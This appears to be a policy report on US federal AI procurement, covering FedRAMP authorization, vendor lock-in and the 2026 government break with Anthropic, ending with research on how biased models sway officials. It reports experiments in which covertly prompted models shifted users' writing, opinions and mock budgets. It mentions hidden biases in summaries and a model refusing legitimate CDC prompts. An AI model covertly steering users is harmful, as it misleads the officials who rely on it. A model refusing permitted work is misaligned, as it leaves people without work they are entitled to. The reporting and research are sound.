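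GSA has since agreed to a dollar trial that carries less of this risk. MeriTalk's *GSA Strikes First OneGov Deal With Small Business for AI Platform* describes an October 2026 agreement with US AI, a Maryland company unrelated to GSA's USAi. Agencies can test its platform for two weeks for $1, then buy licences at up to 30% off until September 2028, and they can choose which approved AI models to run on it. A department can hardly reorganise its work around a product in two weeks, and it knows the discount before it starts.

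## Whether security authorization narrows the choice of vendor

An agency can switch only to a product that has security approval for the kind of data its staff handle. By mid-2025, agencies could use models from at least two developers, even for highly sensitive unclassified data. But for such data, they mostly reached the models through a few large companies, such as Amazon, Google and Palantir.

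### How FedRAMP works

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is a small GSA office that reviews the security of cloud services. Before the Obama administration created it, each agency did its own reviews, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same requirements differently. ProPublica describes the programme's principle as "do once, use many times". The traditional process has five steps.

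1. The agency works out how much harm a leak or failure would do, and so whether it needs a service approved at the Low, Moderate or High level. High is for unclassified data whose loss could have "severe or catastrophic" effects.
2. The vendor hires and pays an outside firm to assess the service against the requirements for that level.
3. An agency that wants the service, known as the sponsor, reviews the assessment and grants its own authority to operate.
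4. FedRAMP's staff review the evidence and list the service as authorized on the FedRAMP Marketplace, a public website.
5. Other agencies reuse the evidence instead of starting again, but each still decides whether the service is safe enough for its own purposes.

Many people have missed that last condition. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that people inside and outside government mistakenly took an authorization to mean that the whole government had accepted the risk. The programme now calls an authorization a "certification" and has replaced Low, Moderate and High with Classes B, C and D, although vendors still use the old names. It has also added Class A as an entry level.

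Moderate is the most widely used level, according to FedRAMP (2025). Published comments on an AI rule may need little protection when an official summarises them, but an unpublished draft of the rule would probably need at least Moderate.

Fitzgerald (2026) says in *FedRAMP 20x* that getting an agency's approval through the traditional process could take 12 to 18 months or more, and that only companies with very large budgets could realistically try. Her employer, Secureframe, sells software for getting through the process. The need for a sponsor also favours vendors that already have government customers, because a newcomer has to persuade an agency to review a product its staff don't yet use.

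### The faster route and the priority for chatbots

In March 2025 GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the paperwork with automated evidence about how a service runs. Under 20x, FedRAMP grants the approval itself, so the vendor doesn't need a sponsor, according to Schellman, a firm that assesses vendors for FedRAMP. Vendors in the first pilot still needed an outside assessor, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 (Archive)*. That pilot offered 12-month authorizations at the Low level.

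On 12 August 2025 the CIO Council, which represents agencies' technology chiefs, asked FedRAMP to put AI chat services first. GSA (2025) said this would delay other FedRAMP projects. Under the criteria that FedRAMP (2025) brought into effect on 18 August, a service had to have:

- business features such as single sign-on, access by role and live usage data;
- a guarantee that nothing a model learns from an agency's data will leave the agency's environment without permission;
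- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the CIO Council;
- a place on GSA's schedule;
- the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

The demand criterion favoured products that agencies already wanted. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, promised in Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025) that a product "in high demand" that meets the criteria will get "the attention it deserves". GSA had announced the first one-dollar deal less than two weeks before the priority began, and offering a product almost free is an easy way to create demand.

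ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list, and Perplexity's research tool was the second. They were still the only two in November 2025 (GSA, 2025). At the end of December, GSA's *AI in action* (2025) described the first three Low authorizations for priority services as "on track".

OpenAI had planned to finish by early November, but FedRAMP's Marketplace lists ChatGPT as authorized from 9 January 2026. That date is probably for Low authorization, because OpenAI (2026) didn't announce Moderate until 27 April. Even with priority, the process seems to have taken about two months longer than planned.

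The AI priority also helped vendors reach the next level, Moderate. The Moderate pilot was closed to the public, and Secureframe's *FedRAMP 20x Phase Two* lists meeting the AI priority criteria as one way to join. Fitzgerald counts 14 participants. FedRAMP (2026) scheduled the Moderate route to open to all cloud providers on 31 August, four months after OpenAI's announcement.

### A product's authorization and access through a cloud

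FedRAMP approves cloud services, and a model is a component of one. A developer can therefore get its own service approved, run its product inside another company's approved system, or offer its models through an approved cloud. Anthropic has used the last two routes and is still seeking approval for its own service.

In June 2025 Amazon's government cloud gained approval to offer both Claude and Meta's Llama at the High security level, according to Washington Technology's *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models* (2025). The approval covered only selected versions, and Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku. Amazon still authorizes each model separately, so approval for an old version doesn't give an agency access to a new one. The wait for new models seems to have been short by September 2026, when Anthropic's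 latest model, Fable 5.1, was already available in Amazon's government cloud.

Anthropic sought security approval for Claude for Government through Palantir. In April 2025 it joined Palantir's FedStart programme, which helps software companies meet FedRAMP's requirements. FedScoop's *Palantir, Anthropic, Google deepen ties on government AI use with Claude partnership* reports that Google's cloud would host the application. An agency could buy Claude from Anthropic but rely on Palantir for the product's security approval and on Google, a rival developer, for hosting. The Marketplace lists the product under Palantir's name, so an analyst who searches for Anthropic may not find it.

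Anthropic's *Offering expanded Claude access across all three branches of government*, from August 2025, offered Claude for Government for High-level work, and the Federal Communications Commission ordered the product in July 2026. MeriTalk reports Anthropic's later statement that it became generally available at High on 30 September 2026. That date probably marks the end of testing for a new desktop version, which entered public beta in July, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026). FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reports that the company planned to make the desktop version generally available within weeks.

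| Developer | Product or route | Level | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Selected Claude models through Amazon Bedrock | High | June 2025 |
| Anthropic | Claude for Government, inside Palantir's system | High | On offer by August 2025; generally available 30 September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude through Google's Vertex AI | High | By July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise | Moderate in process | Not authorized by November 2026 |
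| Meta | Selected Llama models through Amazon's government cloud | High | June 2025 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | Low | Probably 9 January 2026 |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise and its programming interface | Moderate | 27 April 2026 |
| Google | Gemini for Government, which includes High-authorized cloud products | Gemini's own level unclear | November 2026 |
| Several developers | Perplexity Enterprise | Low | 1 February 2026 |
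| Several developers | Perplexity Enterprise | Moderate | 29 October 2026 |

The OpenAI rows cover only products that OpenAI runs itself. Agencies can also use its models through Microsoft, whose Copilot used them in government clouds in early 2026. OpenAI's models may therefore have been available at Moderate or High before April 2026.

The table lists Perplexity under several developers because its product uses models such as Claude and ChatGPT, as FedScoop reports.

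### Counting an agency's lawful choices

The simplest way to measure how much authorization limits an agency's choice is to count the developers it could choose from. A developer counts at a given level on a given date if at least one of its models runs in a cloud service with FedRAMP approval at that level or higher and no order bars the agency from using it. A service approved at High also counts at Moderate and Low. The count may include developers whose models the agency's staff cannot yet use, because the agency still has to grant its own authority to operate.

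The dates above give these minimum counts for a civilian agency, assuming that each route stayed open once it had started.

| Date | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 January 2026 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 March 2026 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 May 2026 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 25 November 2026 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |

The developers in the first row are Anthropic and Meta. OpenAI joins at Low in January 2026 and at Moderate by May. The higher figures in the last row apply if Gemini itself is approved at High. The true counts are probably larger on some dates because Microsoft's clouds offer OpenAI's models.

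The counts fall in March 2026 because the president's order against Anthropic barred agencies from using Claude, even though it had kept all its security approvals. At High, this removes half of the dated options and leaves Meta, which makes Llama, as the only developer in the count.

Security approval also isn't enough to make a model available at the Defense Department. The department has cleared selected Claude models for sensitive unclassified work, but it has also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld one such designation in September 2026. Anthropic says the restriction applies to the use of Claude as a direct part of Defense Department contracts, so Claude isn't an available option for that work.

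The count treats all models as equal substitutes, though they aren't. When the State Department stopped using Claude, it switched to an older model. Even current products may have fewer features in their government versions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says that the approved version lacks some commercial features, and Claude for Government has no web or mobile version. An agency whose staff work on their phones may have fewer usable options than the count includes.

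The count can also miss models that an agency runs itself. FedRAMP covers cloud services, so an agency that downloads Llama onto its own computers needs its own security approval but not necessarily FedRAMP's. Perhaps few agencies have the staff and equipment to run a model well.

### How long the first developer was ahead

A second measure is the number of months between the first developer's arrival and the second's. This gap matters because staff get used to whatever is available first. Its length depends on which kind of access the analyst counts.

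In Amazon's government cloud, Anthropic's and Meta's models were approved at High at the same time, so neither company had a lead. Among the companies' own chat products, Anthropic's was approved at Moderate or above in August 2025, about eight months before OpenAI's in April 2026. But if we count only approvals that a developer obtained for its own service, OpenAI led Anthropic by seven months in late November 2026, and the gap was still growing. Including Google could change any of these results, since Gemini's approval dates are unclear, and so could counting an earlier approval for OpenAI's models at Microsoft.

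The comparison of chat products is probably the most useful for studying habits, because most officials use a chatbot and don't care who holds its authorization. An agency's software team might care more about the cloud routes, which let it build a tool that can use several models.

These leads overstate the effect of authorization if agencies used products before FedRAMP approved them. GSA tells buyers that a cloud provider must have authorization or be "in the process of obtaining" it. The same page lists a discount on Claude Enterprise, which is still in process. ChatGPT was on offer for about five months before it received even Low authorization. Ask Sage's founder complained that the 2025 products hadn't been through FedRAMP, which was true of ChatGPT, but Anthropic was already offering a FedRAMP High version of Claude.

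The Marketplace doesn't reliably show how many agencies waited, although FedRAMP describes it as the authoritative place to check a service's status and its reuse by agencies. The ChatGPT listing shows only one authorization letter, while OpenAI claims more than a million government users. Either very few agencies had filed letters for the product, or the listing omits most of the approvals under which they use it.

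### Early entrants, large clouds and new rivals

ProPublica's investigation of Microsoft's GCC High, a version of its office software for sensitive government data, shows how an early entrant can benefit. The Justice Department approved the product in early 2020 and began to use it. FedRAMP's reviewers then spent almost five years asking Microsoft to explain how it encrypted data moving between servers, and never got the detail they wanted. Agencies could use the product during the review, and it spread across the government.

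By late 2024 the reviewers felt they had little choice but to authorize the product, largely because so many agencies already used it. A new vendor with the same gaps in its documentation but no users would have had a much weaker case for approval. Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and blames the lack of a standard for the diagrams FedRAMP requested. GSA says it has since strengthened its oversight.

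A former reviewer told ProPublica that Coalfire and Kratos, two outside assessors hired by Microsoft, privately admitted they couldn't get the information for a proper assessment. Kratos stands by its official recommendation. Every vendor pays its own assessor, so the conflict of interest doesn't obviously favour one company, but an assessor probably has more to lose by upsetting Microsoft than by upsetting a start-up. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) presents ProPublica's findings about cloud computing as a warning for AI.

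FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. Former employees told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp, which would make approval easier for all vendors. FedRAMP had added a record 124 services in fiscal 2025 by late August. Priority review should be valuable when staff are so few, but less so if approval is easy. Easy approval would also narrow agencies' choice less, while giving them less assurance that an alternative product is safe.

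There is good evidence that 20x has let in new vendors. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* credits the removal of the sponsor requirement with allowing new kinds of service, though the largest group was compliance software. In June 2026, FedRAMP's Marketplace homepage counted 37 services approved through 20x, out of 557 in total. Of the four developers in the table of dates, only OpenAI clearly got its own product approved this way. Perplexity received the first Moderate approval under the full 2026 rules, which is encouraging for smaller vendors but doesn't reduce agencies' dependence on the developers whose models it uses.

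Amazon's approval widened the choice of developers at High more, because it covered two developers at once. But agencies that use this route depend on Amazon to offer each new model and get it authorized. The approval process therefore seems to narrow the choice of cloud more than the choice of developer.

New developers may find the High level harder to reach in 2027. FedRAMP will stop accepting new services through the traditional route on 11 June and plans to make 20x available at High early in the year, after a pilot. MeriTalk reports that the pilot will focus on large cloud infrastructure and platforms, so chat products may have to wait. In August 2025, FedRAMP hoped to open 20x widely at Low and Moderate by January 2026, but applications opened about seven months late. If 20x at High were similarly delayed, new developers could for a time reach that level only through a company that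 already has approval, unless FedRAMP kept the traditional route open longer.

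## How hard it is for an agency to leave a vendor

An agency that may lawfully use a rival's model still has to move its work there. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, which forced many agencies to leave the same developer at once. Those that used Claude mainly as a chatbot or coding tool seem to have coped within days or weeks. The Pentagon, which had built Claude into military systems, took more than seven months.

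### The order and the courts

The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wouldn't allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude immediately, but gave some, such as the Defense Department, six months to do so. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

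Anthropic won in California. The US District Court for the Northern District of California paused the order and one designation on 26 March. Its final ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), came on 27 August and held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. Agencies can still drop Claude for ordinary reasons.

An appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation of Anthropic on 25 September, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contract work, but the ruling against the wider ban stands.

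On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse expects the court to grant it, because since 2018 the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

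### How to measure an exit

Two numbers would describe most of the difficulty of leaving a vendor. Exit time is the number of days from the decision to leave until staff can do the same work with another product. Quality lost is how much worse the work is during that time and afterwards.

To measure quality, an office could keep a fixed set of its own tasks, such as 100 documents to summarise, and count how many each product handles acceptably. If the old product managed 80 and the new one manages 72, quality has fallen to 72 ÷ 80, or 90% of its former level. The office can then combine quality and time:

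lost days = sum, over each day, of (1 − quality that day ÷ quality before)

Suppose an agency's chatbot is offline for 10 days and then runs at 90% of its former quality for 50 days, until a better model arrives. The agency loses 10 + (50 × 0.1) = 15 days of AI-assisted work. Another agency takes 200 days to move but keeps the old model running until the new one is ready, so it loses nothing.

The second agency is still more dependent, because it could have lost up to 200 days of work if its vendor had disappeared overnight. An agency should publish both its exit time, which measures how much notice it needs, and its lost days, which measure how much work it lost with the notice it actually got.

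No agency appears to have published either number for its exit from Claude. The court record mostly contains dates on which agencies switched Claude off. We can learn little about dependence from those dates, because an agency can block a website in an afternoon however much its staff need it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude "effective immediately", and the Department of Homeland Security's leaders ordered firewall blocks. HHS announced that it would disable Claude and, on the Monday after the order, told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An agency that had planned for an exit would have known its dependencies before it announced the shutdown.

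### What agencies replaced and how fast

The court record and press reports allow a rough comparison.

| Agency | Use of Claude | Replacement | Time after the order | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | StateChat, its internal chatbot | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | About two weeks | Knowledge cutoff 13 months earlier |
| Treasury | Coding by about 100 engineers | OpenAI and Google tools | Claude gone within about a week | None, according to a spokesman |
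| HHS | Chat and drafting | Probably other models | Shutdown announced at once | No figures |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Elsa, its internal chatbot | Google's Gemini | Completion date unclear | No figures |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Projects it funds | None at first | Work paused within about a week | The paused work |
| Defense Department | Classified systems, including Maven | Models from OpenAI and xAI, among others | 220 days | None lasting, according to a senior official |

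The State Department left its vendor quickly, but the replacement, GPT-4.1, was an older model whose knowledge ended almost a year before OMB issued its April 2025 memos on AI. Claude Sonnet 4.5's knowledge ended two months after them. An official polishing an email might have noticed no difference after the switch. But one who asked StateChat about federal AI rules in mid-March could have got an answer based on the previous administration's policy, unless the official pasted in the new memos or the chatbot could look them up.

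At the FDA, a contractor may have done much of the work of switching models. FedScoop reports that the agency began moving Elsa to Gemini after the order. According to the district court, a company that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model to serve an FDA contract. The court doesn't name the product, but it was probably Elsa. If so, the contractor may have borne some of the switching cost, and the FDA's own budget would understate the total.

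The nuclear agency complied in the most disruptive way. It told its teams to pause funded work that used Claude, and sent stop-work orders to Anthropic. The work stopped, though the reason may have been caution about the president's order more than any technical difficulty.

In court, the government's lawyers described the civilian agencies as "choosing amongst optional AI models". If Claude was optional, these agencies didn't depend on it much. But the lawyers used this description to argue that the agencies had issued no orders a court could review. The court rejected that argument for eight agencies besides the Pentagon (MeriTalk lists all eight). It ruled on what the orders did to Anthropic, so its decision doesn't settle how hard Claude was to replace.

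The civilian exits may understate how hard leaving can be, for two reasons. HHS had rolled out Claude less than three months before the order, so staff had little time to build anything around it. The court also paused the order after four weeks, so civilian agencies never had to manage for a year without Claude. Several came back to it, and HHS later tried to keep it through a no-bid award.

### The Pentagon's seven months

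US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judson, Wingrove and Eastland report in *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products* that Palantir negotiated a deal in the second half of that year to use Anthropic's tools in its Maven Smart System, a platform for organising intelligence and battlefield data.

On 5 March 2026 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By 1 May, 63 days after the president's order, the department had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems, as Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. It was still testing replacements in early June, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the official in charge of research and engineering,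 said about 90% of the classified work had moved. The department announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products on 5 October, 220 days after the order and about five weeks after the deadline.

Accounts conflict over whether Maven, the department's main intelligence platform, still used Claude in the final months. Michael told reporters that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The BBC's sources said that the department was still using Claude about a week before the October announcement, including in operations against Iran, and described Claude as embedded in Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, republished by MyJoyOnline). Some of these sources may have been describing Maven as it was earlier in the year, in which case both accounts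 could be true.

The technical work alone would probably have taken less than the 220 days. The department was also signing contracts, approving new models for classified data and, from the day after the order, fighting a war with Iran. Some staff may have delayed because they preferred Claude. One former senior official told the BBC that there had been concern about moving to OpenAI and other tools.

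Michael says the change has "been great". He says Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. He helped bring about the break with Anthropic and offered no test results, so his claims need independent support. If he is right, switching was hard for the Pentagon mostly because it took a long time, and it ended up with models at least as good.

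Michael also called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, whatever one thinks of the dispute. He gave the example of a sole supplier that falls behind its competitors. A buyer that depended on it would have to wait months to benefit from a better model, even if the two were on good terms.

### A second interruption in June

On 12 June the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The government was worried that users could get around the models' safety restrictions, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to new safeguards.

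It is unclear how much those 18 days disrupted work inside the US government, since export controls mainly restrict supply abroad. But the episode shows why counting vendors doesn't fully measure resilience. If an agency loses access to one new model, it can fall back on an older one from the same developer, often with few changes to its software. After the February order, an agency needed a different developer. An exit plan should cover both cases, though planning for the loss of one model is much cheaper.

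### Chat windows and systems built around a model

A simple chatbot takes what an official types, adds standing instructions, sends both to a model and displays the reply. To replace the model, engineers connect the chatbot to another model, adjust the instructions and test the answers. The official reads each reply and can spot many of the problems that remain.

In a larger system, a model's reply often goes to another program. The BBC's sources said that Maven organised satellite images and drone footage, and that its data then went to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. If a new model labels an object differently or leaves out a field that the next program needs, the error can pass through several other programs before anyone sees it.

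Small differences in accuracy compound over a chain of steps. Suppose a task has five steps, and a new model gets each one right 95% of the time, where the old model almost never failed. If the errors are independent, the new model completes the whole task only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. Engineers who tested each step separately might think the new model was nearly ready.

Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the Pentagon's delay shows that these models are "not just plug and play". Her explanation is consistent with the difference between the Pentagon and the State Department, but the Pentagon's longer use, greater size and classified data would also have slowed it down.

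One defence official's experience suggests how much a model's usefulness depends on the tools and data connected to it. The official, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent that they can use it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which had no programming interface (API), no link to the official's inbox and no way to build agents. A photograph with the same article shows a GenAI.mil team teaching sailors to build agents, so access may vary. The time saving is one person's estimate. The limits that slow the official down would also make GenAI.mil's models easier to replace.

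### What an agency can take with it

Garland, the procurement lawyer who warned of "cognitive incumbency", argued that agencies can move their data but not much of what they have built with it. His distinction is useful, but some of what agencies can't move is easy to rebuild.

| Item | Does it move? | Work for the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and chat histories | Yes | Export them and check that they are complete |
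| Prompts and templates | Yes, as text | Test and reword them for the new model |
| Search index | Only with the embedding model that made it | Process the original documents again |
| Fine-tuned model | Usually not, if the developer keeps the underlying model private | Train another model on the same examples |
| Agents | The instructions move, but many connections don't | Rebuild links to email and databases, and review permissions |
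| Test tasks with approved answers | Yes | Run them on each candidate |
| Staff's knowledge of a model's mistakes | Only in part | Learn where the new model goes wrong |

A search index made of embeddings works only with the embedding model that produced them, because another model would turn the same documents into different numbers. But an agency can often replace the model that writes the answers and keep the embedding model, since the two may come from different companies.

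Rebuilding the index needn't cost much either. An agency with two million pages of about 500 tokens each would have to reprocess about one billion tokens, which would cost $100 at an illustrative price of $0.10 per million. Checking that officials still find the right documents would cost far more, because people have to do it.

Fine-tuned models are harder to replace. An agency can train another model if it kept its training examples, but it has to start over if it let a contractor keep them. Agents are somewhere in between. Their instructions are ordinary text, but replacing an agent that can read an official's email and file a form requires new connections and a new security review.

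Models also differ in what they refuse to do. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic and its partners had to work out a fix. An office that studies dangerous diseases or cyberattacks could run into the same problem after switching vendors, so its test tasks should include legitimate sensitive requests.

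Garland's prediction that agencies will lose most of what they build therefore seems too strong for chatbots and search tools. It is more plausible for agents and fine-tuned models, but the 2026 exits provide little evidence, because civilian agencies had built few of these and the Pentagon hasn't disclosed what it had to rebuild.

### Platforms, programming access and contract terms

A platform with models from several vendors can make leaving one of them much faster. When GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi after the president's order, users could presumably switch to other developers' models the same day. An agency whose only AI product was Claude Enterprise had to find, approve and set up a replacement.

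The same platform, USAi, made it easy for GSA to remove Anthropic for every agency that used it, whether or not the agency wanted to switch. One alert announced the suspension to all of them. A shared platform thus reduces agencies' dependence on a developer but lets whoever runs the platform remove that developer for every agency at once.

Access to several models is also less useful if nobody has tried them. An agency that has run its test tasks on a second model knows what it would lose by switching and can prepare. The Pentagon already has to do some of this work when it adopts a new version of Claude. According to the district court, Claude models can't be updated like ordinary software, so a new version has to replace the old one completely, and cloud providers and the department test it before approving it for use. An office that does this for every new version has already practised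 much of what it would do to switch vendors.

API access can make it easier or harder for an agency to leave a vendor, depending on whether the agency keeps the parts of its tools that are specific to one developer small and separate from the rest. An agency can use an API to spread its requests over several developers, as Garland wants. But an agency that uses one to build a dozen tools around features only one developer offers would have more trouble switching than an agency that uses only a chat window.

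OMB's purchasing memo, M-25-22, tells agencies to protect themselves against lock-in when they buy AI, including through contract terms on knowledge transfer, data and model portability, and clear pricing. Data portability is fairly easy to enforce, because an agency can ask for an export and check it. Model portability terms help much less with a closed model. An agency can't take Claude or ChatGPT with it when it leaves, and contractual rights to a fine-tuned version are of little use if that version runs only on the developer's servers. A fine-tuned copy of a downloadable model, such as Meta's Llama, avoids this problem.

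GSA's draft AI clause would partly address Garland's complaint about portability if it listed the items in the table above, set a deadline for handing them over and required the vendor to keep the old service running during the move. The last requirement may be the most valuable, since running both products at once keeps a slow exit from interrupting work.

Companies' objections to other parts of the draft also affect how easily agencies can leave a vendor, because when a developer refuses a condition, agencies have one fewer vendor to switch to. For example, in January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the right to "any lawful use", and within two months the department had lost the only developer whose model Michael says it relied on.

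An agency could find out its exit time without waiting for a crisis. Once a year, an office could switch off its main model for a week, do its normal work with another, and record what failed. The office would be somewhat less productive during the drill, but the agency would get the numbers it needs before negotiating a renewal.

### When the government can expel a vendor

In 2026 the government ended its relationship with Anthropic, and Anthropic had the most to lose. Agencies usually worry instead that a vendor will raise its price or withdraw its product.

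Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, but the company told the court that the government's actions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The estimated loss was much larger than the contract because Hegseth had also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic gave its revenue estimate while suing to stop the ban, and the government replied that the company's valuation had risen. The court thought Anthropic had been doing well because the injunction protected it.

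The government's behaviour suggests that it still wanted Claude when it banned the model. Three days before the order, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened to obtain it without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what national security requires. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, reportedly used Anthropic's Mythos model later in the spring.

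Civilian agencies also kept buying. An Energy Department official said that "everybody wants" Claude, and the Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). Anthropic claims that use across federal civilian agencies grew about twentyfold in a year. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* notes that nobody has independently verified this figure. These agencies may have returned because they couldn't find an adequate substitute, or just because they liked the product and the court had made it available again.

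The type of deployment affects who can end the service. Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model that is already running on Pentagon systems, according to undisputed evidence in the California case. The Pentagon could therefore keep using Claude for months after its relationship with Anthropic broke down. An agency that uses a vendor's commercial chat service lacks this protection, because the service runs on computers that the vendor controls or rents.

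Other developers could face the same treatment. The appeals court held that a supplier can be a supply chain risk, even without hostile intent, if its restrictions might limit functions the government considers necessary, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the court also gave weight to the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. Every developer trains its own models, and most limit how customers may use them. An agency that relies on any one developer could therefore lose access to its models because of a dispute that doesn't involve the agency.

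The threat of expulsion gives the government strong leverage over a vendor that openly refuses its terms. The threat is much less useful against a model that leaves certain objections out of its summaries, because officials would first have to notice the omissions. Michael's memo justifying the designation warned that Claude could contain "hidden biases", but the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. Replacing Claude with another developer's model doesn't make hidden biases any easier to find.

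## How far an AI model can shape what officials write and decide

A model's hidden bias affects policy only if it influences what officials write or decide. In experiments, models instructed to take one side have shifted people's writing, opinions and mock budgets. Models without such instructions have also favoured their own developers in some tests, though the effects are often small and differ between companies. The people in these experiments were volunteers, and their work didn't go through the checks that an agency's documents do.

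### What officials already use models for

In March 2026 a Senate administrator approved three AI products for use with Senate data. According to 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*, staff can use Copilot to draft and edit documents, summarise information, do research, and prepare talking points and briefing material. FedScoop notes that in 2023 the Senate had allowed chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data.

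An aide working on an AI bill spends much of the day on tasks like these, but the memo doesn't show how many aides use the products or for which subjects. Under its licensing rule, each employee gets one free licence, for either Gemini or ChatGPT, and everyone gets Copilot free. This may narrow aides' choice of developer. An aide who chose ChatGPT that spring and checked its answers with Copilot would probably have been using OpenAI's models both times.

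ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Transportation Department planned to write regulations with its version of Gemini. More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before, where the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. He typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document an agency uses to announce a planned rule. One employee recalled that it lacked the text of the regulation.

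The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of a meeting. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

The 80% to 90% figure is one attendee's recollection of a presenter's estimate, and four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no plan to use AI for rulemaking elsewhere. The draft was about aviation, not AI, but a department that lets a model write most of an aviation rule is using it for the same kind of work an AI rule would require.

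### Experiments with models told to take a side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others got suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had secretly prompted to argue for one side.

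People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that it was good, and an assistant that criticised it had an equally strong effect in the other direction. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, so they hadn't simply copied the suggestions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group.

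The effect on writing was 0.5 standard deviations, and the effect on opinions was 0.22. The effect on writing matters more for a government memo, because its readers see the text whether or not its author believes it.

Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues found similar effects among 2,582 people writing about subjects such as the death penalty. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that opinions moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Warnings about the bias didn't help. The team's paper, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, adds that suggestions that appeared as people typed influenced them more than the same text shown statically.

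Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested decisions as well as opinions. They asked 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a mayor and divide money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Each volunteer then discussed the budget with a GPT-3.5 chatbot that had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

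Democrats who got the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal one raised education by 5.0 and cut public safety by 6.6. Noticing the bias didn't protect people. Those who said they knew more about AI were slightly less affected, but that knowledge wasn't assigned at random, so something else about them may explain the difference.

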